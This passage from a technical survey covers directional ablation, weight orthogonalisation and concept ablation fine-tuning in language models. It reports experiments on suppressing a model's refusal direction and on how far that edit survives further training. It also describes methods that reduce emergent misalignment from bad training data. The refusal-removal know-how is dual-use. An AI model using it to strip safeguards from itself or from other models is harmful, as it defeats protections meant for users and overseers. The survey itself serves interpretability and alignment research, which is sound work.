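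Directional ablation is also a gradient step on a score. The score −½(r·x)² has gradient −r(r·x), so a step with α = 1 gives x − r(r·x). The same step on the score −½(r·x − 2.8)² gives affine ablation at a reference value of 2.8.

Zhu and Khalili also prove that this approach works only for scores that are at most quadratic. If the update is affine, the gradient of the score must be affine too, so the score's second derivatives are constant and it has no terms above degree two. A more complicated probe needs a calculation at runtime.

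To test whether the dependence on the input helps, they replaced each activation's update with the average update over the training set. The probe and the average push stayed the same. On TruthfulQA with Llama-2-7B, a judge model rated the answers for truthfulness, and for informativeness to penalise evasive replies. The combined score is the product of the two rates:

| Update | Truthful, % | Combined score, % |
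| --- | --- | --- |
| Quadratic probe, varies with the input | 41.6 | 20.4 |
| Quadratic probe, averaged | 38.6 | 13.5 |
| Linear probe | 38.1 | 13.3 |
| Difference in means | 39.5 | 18.8 |

Averaging the update removed nearly all of the quadratic probe's advantage over the linear one, which is good evidence that the dependence on the input matters. But the difference in means came within 1.6 points of the full WAQS method on the combined score. Its cross-entropy loss was also lower, 2.17 against 2.41, which makes the perplexity of WAQS about 27% higher. This gap is hard to reconcile with the reported KL divergences from the original model, which are below 0.01 for both methods.

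WAQS did better at suppressing sycophancy, where it changed the probability of the sycophantic answer about twice as much as a linear probe did. The baselines add fixed vectors or rotate the activation, so these experiments don't compare WAQS with directional ablation.

Whether an edit can be built into the weights also depends on where it is made. For truthfulness, WAQS changed the output of a single attention head, which comes from a matrix. An update to the whole residual stream generally has to be applied while the model runs, because editing one layer's weights can't change what earlier layers wrote. The exception is projection applied to every matrix that writes to the stream. In 4,096 dimensions, a full matrix A needs about 16.8 million multiplications per token at each edited location, while a rank-four version needs about 65,000.

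No affine update can reproduce the switch in CAST. If an affine map leaves every activation on one side of a threshold unchanged, it must leave all activations unchanged, because the values on one side determine the whole map. A linear layer can therefore vary the size of an edit smoothly, but it can't turn the edit off across a whole region and keep it on elsewhere. It can come close if ordinary activations lie mostly in a lower-dimensional subspace. *AlphaSteer* uses this idea by constraining its steering term to stay near zero for ordinary prompts.

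This limit applies to linear layers, and a transformer also has nonlinear ones. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* gives the formula for the gated MLPs in most current models, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen. In such an MLP, a neuron that receives the normalised stream h contributes

φ(p·h)·(q·h)·w

where p, q and w are its weight vectors and φ is a nonlinear function. In principle, one such neuron could perform a conditional projection. If q is r and w is −r/3.93, the neuron subtracts the component of h along r, multiplied by φ(p·h)/3.93. With the function SiLU as φ, a condition score p·h of 4 gives φ = 3.93 and removes the whole component. A score of −4 gives −0.07 and changes the component by only 2%.

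This construction follows from the formula but seems to have no published test. It has several drawbacks. The neuron receives the component after normalisation, so it subtracts the right amount from the stream only if the stream's size is nearly constant at that layer. Many of these MLPs have no biases, which fixes the threshold at zero. The strength also varies with the condition score, so a prompt that scores 8 instead of 4 would lose about twice its component along r. Each layer would also need its own neuron, either added to the MLP or replacing one the model already uses.

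## What further training does to each kind of removal

Developers and users often fine-tune a released model, training it further on their own data. Even if directional ablation and weight orthogonalisation give identical outputs before fine-tuning, their outputs can differ afterwards.

If the projection stays on during training, the component along r remains zero whatever the weights learn. Orthogonalising the weights doesn't constrain later updates. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the stream just after a write. For a writer with input t, one step of gradient descent with step size η changes the matrix by −η·g·tᵀ. An orthogonalised writer starts with rᵀW = 0, and after one step rᵀW is −η(r·g)tᵀ. The matrix can therefore write along r again as soon as doing so would lower the loss. With the projection in place, the gradient also passes back through P, so the change is −η(Pg)tᵀ,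 which has no component along r.

For example, take r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), t = (1, 1), g = (−1, 0, 0) and η = 0.1. Without the projection, the step adds (0.1, 0, 0) to both columns of the writer, so its output for the same t gains a component of 0.12 along r. With the projection, the step adds (0.064, −0.048, 0) to each column, and the component along r stays at zero.

This second result holds for plain gradient descent. Most language models are trained with Adam, which rescales each entry of the gradient separately. Its first step uses only the signs of the entries, so it would add (0.1, −0.1, 0) to each column, which has a component of −0.02 along the removed direction. The projection removes this component from the output while it is on, but the component would reappear if the projection were switched off after training. To keep a weight edit intact under any optimiser, the training code can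 orthogonalise the writers again after every step, but someone who downloads an edited model and fine-tunes it with standard software won't do this.

Neither precaution guarantees that the behaviour stays away, because training might produce it through some other direction.

### Brevity and refusal after fine-tuning

Glass and colleagues tested how long weight edits keep their effect. They took five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and either amplified the brevity direction or suppressed the refusal direction. They then trained all the parameters of each model in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the model to reproduce about 262,000 example answers from OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had the model generate answers and rewarded those that a separate reward model scored highly. They did not choose either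 dataset to undo the edits.

Their first measure, behavioural preservation, is the share of the edit's effect that survives training. For brevity it is

(L_original − L_trained) / (L_original − L_edited)

where L is the average length of an answer in tokens. A value of 1 means that the whole effect survived, and 0 means that answers returned to their original length. Values above 1 mean that training strengthened the effect.

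Amplifying the brevity direction shortened answers from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens on average. (The edit used the layer-specific strengths mentioned earlier.) After training, the lengths were:

| Model | Original | Edited | After SFT | Preserved, SFT | After RLHF | Preserved, RLHF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 1.00 | 54.6 | 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 1.18 | 77.4 | 1.09 |
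| Llama-3-8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 1.22 | 75.1 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 0.29 | 15.3 | 1.13 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | −0.03 | 74.5 | 0.96 |

On average, 73% of the effect survived SFT, but no single model was close to the average. The three Llama models kept all of the effect, and SOLAR lost all of it. Qwen3-14B's answers were already short, so its low score reflects a change of only about 10 tokens.

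Preservation compares the trained model with the original, so it also includes any effect the training would have had on an unedited model. Glass and colleagues found that RLHF shortened the unedited models' answers too, from 107.8 to 95.9 tokens. Compared with these trained but unedited models, the edited ones kept about 86% of the original gap on average, whereas the preservation scores put this at 103%. There is no matching control for brevity after SFT, so the overshoot in two Llama models might come from OpenOrca's answers being short, and part of SOLAR's reversal might also have happened without the edit.

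For refusal, an average of 31% of the edit's effect survived SFT, ranging from −4% in SOLAR to 56% in Llama-3-8B, and 98% survived RLHF. The refusal results include SFT controls, which are unedited models given the same training. SOLAR's control also refused more often after SFT, and compared with it, the edited model kept about 30% of the initial effect. Comparing all five models with their controls raises the average from 31% to about 38%, so SFT still removed most of the effect.

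Glass and colleagues attribute the loss to pressure from the training data. They estimate that about 0.1% of the OpenOrca answers, some 260 examples, are refusals, while few examples directly oppose brevity. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it directly by varying the share of refusals. SOLAR also lost its brevity edit without any examples that directly opposed brevity.

Glass and colleagues warn against reading the results as a comparison of SFT with RLHF, because the data and settings differ. SFT used a learning rate ten times higher and more than twice as many steps, so it probably changed the weights much more. They updated every parameter in both kinds of training, as a worst case for the edits. Many users instead train small added matrices, a method called LoRA. The edits might last longer under LoRA, but the experiment didn't include it.

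### What happens to the edited matrices

If training had simply undone the edit, the writers would have recovered what they used to write along r. The second measure, the vector recovery ratio, looks for this in the attention and MLP output matrices:

ρ = (|rᵀW_trained| − |rᵀW_edited|) / (|rᵀW_original| − |rᵀW_edited|)

The row rᵀW contains the component of each column of W along r, and the bars denote its length. A ratio of 0 means training left the row's length at its edited value, and 1 means the row is as long as it was before the edit. Over the 20 runs, ρ averaged 0.004 and never reached 0.02.

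The ratio compares only lengths, so it can't distinguish an update that restores the old row from one that writes something new along r. Glass and colleagues therefore also measured a reversal fraction,

−⟨U, E⟩ / |E|²

where E is the change made by the edit and U the change made by training. ⟨U, E⟩ is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |E|² is the sum of the squared entries of E.

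The two measures, ρ and the reversal fraction, can differ. In the earlier proof, the writer matrix W had an original row rᵀW of (0.6, −0.2), which orthogonalisation set to (0, 0). If training then changes the row to (0.006, −0.002), both measures equal 1%. If training instead changes it to (0.002, 0.006), ρ is still 1%, but the reversal fraction is zero because the new row is perpendicular to the original.

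The trained models were closer to the second case. The table gives the averages, together with how much training changed the writers along r compared with random directions:

| Edit and training | Vector recovery ratio | Reversal fraction | Change along r, relative to random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brevity, SFT | 0.04% | 0.04% | 1.65 times |
| Brevity, RLHF | 0.01% | 0.01% | 3.45 times |
| Refusal, SFT | 1.02% | 0.27% | 2.52 times |
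| Refusal, RLHF | 0.53% | 0.04% | 4.06 times |

The largest reversal fraction in any run was 0.79%, in SOLAR after SFT on the refusal edit. The behaviour also recovered most in that run, but across all runs behavioural recovery did not correlate significantly with ρ (0.23, p = 0.32).

Training changed the writers more along r than along random directions. But in the six runs with a fully orthogonalised refusal direction, the new rows had an average cosine of only 0.071 with the original ones. Unrelated rows of this size would typically have a cosine below 0.02, so training moved the rows slightly towards the old pattern, but not nearly enough to restore it.

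### Whether the behaviour returns by another route

Glass and colleagues conclude that the models work around the edit instead of undoing it. Their measurements rule out a return of the original weights, but they don't yet show that the behaviour no longer depends on r. A matrix W can still write a lot along r even when the row rᵀW has a very small norm.

The amount the row writes along r is its dot product with the input t, which depends on how well the two line up. Suppose the original row had length 1 and a cosine of 0.05 with an input of length 10, so that it wrote 0.5 along r. A trained row of length 0.02 with a cosine of 0.5 with the same input would write 0.1, a fifth of the original amount, despite being one fiftieth as long. Such an alignment is likely because each step of gradient descent changes the row by a multiple of an input from the training data.

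The behaviour could also have returned in other ways that leave ρ small. Glass and colleagues did not measure the token embeddings, which also write to the stream, or the query, key and value matrices, which read from it. The refusal edit was only partial in Qwen3-14B and SOLAR, the two models in which it lost most of its effect, so later blocks could have learned to respond more strongly to the remaining component. The three Llama models all had the full edit, so the difference could equally come from the model family. Later blocks could also have learned to respond less to the amplified component.

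Glass and colleagues expect that r no longer controls the recovered behaviour, but they say they have not tested this. One could test it by measuring r·x on the same prompts in the original, edited and trained models, then applying directional ablation with the old r to the trained model. If the behaviour disappeared again, training had relearned the same direction. If it survived, a new difference in means might reveal the direction that now controls it, and ablating that direction would check the finding. Copying the trained weights into the edited model one block at a time would then show which changes bring the behaviour back.

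Researchers have done parts of this in related settings. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) deletes the neurons most associated with a concept, retrains the model until its performance recovers, and searches again for the neurons that represent the concept. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. The method penalises changes to a small set of internal features during training. This suppresses the bad behaviour at first, but it can return under extended training, and causal evidence suggests that upstream computation bypasses the protected features.

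A recovered behaviour may use a new route or one that already existed. Glass and colleagues suggest that a model that can already refuse may only need to strengthen existing circuits. Ahmad and colleagues provide some support for this from single neurons. They argue that a downstream neuron may already oppose an upstream one in the unmodified model, so deleting the upstream neuron lifts this opposition and the model appears to repair itself without any training. A similar existing mechanism could explain how a few hundred examples restore a behaviour, but nobody seems to have looked for one in a model with an orthogonalised direction.

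Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, edited weights that write to the residual stream of Qwen2.5-14B to remove a small set of directions that separate a reckless speaker from a cautious one. When Nadaf extracted the directions again from the edited model, about 97% of the result lay inside the subspace that the edit had targeted. Other weights were presumably still writing to that subspace, because the stream could have no component there if the edit had removed the same directions from every weight that writes to it.

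Nadaf also added the directions to the edited model's residual stream from outside, and the behaviour appeared at the same dose as in the unedited model. Nadaf treats this as a sign that the edit only suppressed the behaviour. But the edit can't block a vector that the model's own components didn't write, and it doesn't change how the blocks read the stream. The added vector would probably still produce the behaviour after a complete orthogonalisation, whereas directional ablation would remove the vector at the next projection.

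### Concept ablation fine-tuning

The same projection can also control what a model learns. Casademunt and colleagues proposed this in 2025 under the name concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT). Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, describe the procedure:

1. Fine-tune the model on the task and record how its residual-stream activations change.
2. Find the main directions of this change, either by principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, or with a sparse autoencoder.
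3. Read the texts that activate each direction most strongly, and select the directions that represent the unwanted concept.
4. Fine-tune the original model again, projecting the selected directions out of the stream at a few layers in both the forward and backward passes.
5. Remove the projection before using the model.

CAFT differs from ordinary directional ablation in its last step, after which the model can again write along the deleted directions, as its original weights still do. CAFT is meant only to stop the new training from relying on those directions.

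CAFT is best known for its use against emergent misalignment from insecure code. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) report that it reduced the rate of misaligned answers about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. They measured this with the projection switched off, so the effect lasted after the intervention ended.

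Chen and colleagues, in their 2025 work on persona vectors (difference-in-means directions for character traits), proposed what looks like the opposite. Their preventative steering adds the unwanted trait's vector to the stream during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Both methods can work, for different reasons. In the invented brevity example, long answers have an average component of 2.8 along r and brief ones 7.8. Suppose a model that writes long answers trains on brief ones, and that it can fit them only by raising this component to 7.8:

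| During training | Change the weights learn | Component after training, intervention off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No intervention | +5 | 7.8 |
| Adding 5r | 0 | 2.8 |
| Subtracting 5r | +10 | 12.8 |
| Projecting out r | 0 | 2.8 |

Adding 5r already provides the component along r needed to fit the training data, so the weights have nothing left to learn in that direction. Projection removes any change the weights make along r, so the change has no effect. Subtraction should make the weights learn a larger component along r, because they must offset the amount subtracted before they can fit the data.

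Drake and Eberstadt saw this backfire in a 7-billion-parameter model that they trained on bad medical advice. Without steering, 24.2% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. When they steered it away from the misaligned direction during training, the rate rose to 49.7%, and the rise occurred in all three training runs, which used different random seeds. Steering along random directions gave 15.5% to 19.4%. The choice between projection and subtraction mainly affects precision when ablating at run time, but during training it can determine whether the intervention reduces a behaviour or doubles it.

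### During training, after training, or in the gradient

Nadaf compared several ways of projecting one subspace out of Qwen2.5-14B. After ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice, 27.7% of the model's answers to a wide set of questions were misaligned. Projecting the subspace out of the activations throughout training reduced this to 0.0%, while projecting out a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Projecting out the original subspace only after training, while the model generated answers, removed 36% of the misalignment (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%).

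Once the model has learned the behaviour, much of it no longer depends on these directions at the edited layers. The result also depends on how many layers are ablated. In a 32-billion-parameter model, Drake and Eberstadt lowered the rate from 21.4% to 9.8% by ablating the model's own direction in a band of layers, and to 3.1% by ablating it in all layers, though the answers became less coherent. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) reports a sharper contrast for another learned behaviour. Setting a few sparse autoencoder features to zero during generation left its rate at 88%, while fine-tuning with those features held at zero brought it to 0%.

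Nadaf also tried projecting the subspace out of the writers' gradients instead of the activations. This had no effect: 26.6% of answers were misaligned, against 26.7% without the filter. The filter probably failed because the original writers could already write along these directions. It froze that ability without removing it, so other changes could still use what the writers produced. If the writers had been free of the subspace from the start, filtering plain gradients would have kept the stream clear, as a projection at every write does. The two experiments aren't exactly comparable, though, because the gradient experiment trained only the writers, while the activation experiment also trained other matrices.

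The projection had a serious drawback. The model was supposed to keep the narrow behaviour in its training data, but its score for this fell from 0.902 to 0.000. Nadaf points out that this score and the main result aren't independent, because both come from the same alignment scale. Giving reckless advice on one subject may also be part of what the directions represent. In either case, the experiment shows that the projection prevented the targeted behaviour, but not that it left the rest of the training intact.

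Riché and colleagues designed their comparison to detect this kind of drawback. In each of nine experiments, the training data combined a trait the model should learn, such as answering in French, with one it should not, such as emergent misalignment. On average, CAFT gave a worse trade-off between the two than preventative steering did. It also did worse than the researchers' proposed adapters, which supply the unwanted trait during training through a removable set of weights.

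The ranking is tentative because the confidence intervals are wide and, in four of the nine experiments, the result for preventative steering was the best of three variants, while CAFT had only one. The version of CAFT tested also took its directions from a model trained on separate examples of the unwanted trait rather than on the task itself.

A hard projection may still have an advantage over a penalty. Nadaf reports that, with a projection, the behaviour did not return during a second pass through the training data. According to Nadaf's summary, Chen and colleagues found that penalising movement along a trait's direction failed because the model learned to represent the trait along other directions. A projection also leaves those other directions open, so its success in one model with one fine-tuning method may depend on how much of the behaviour the chosen subspace covers.
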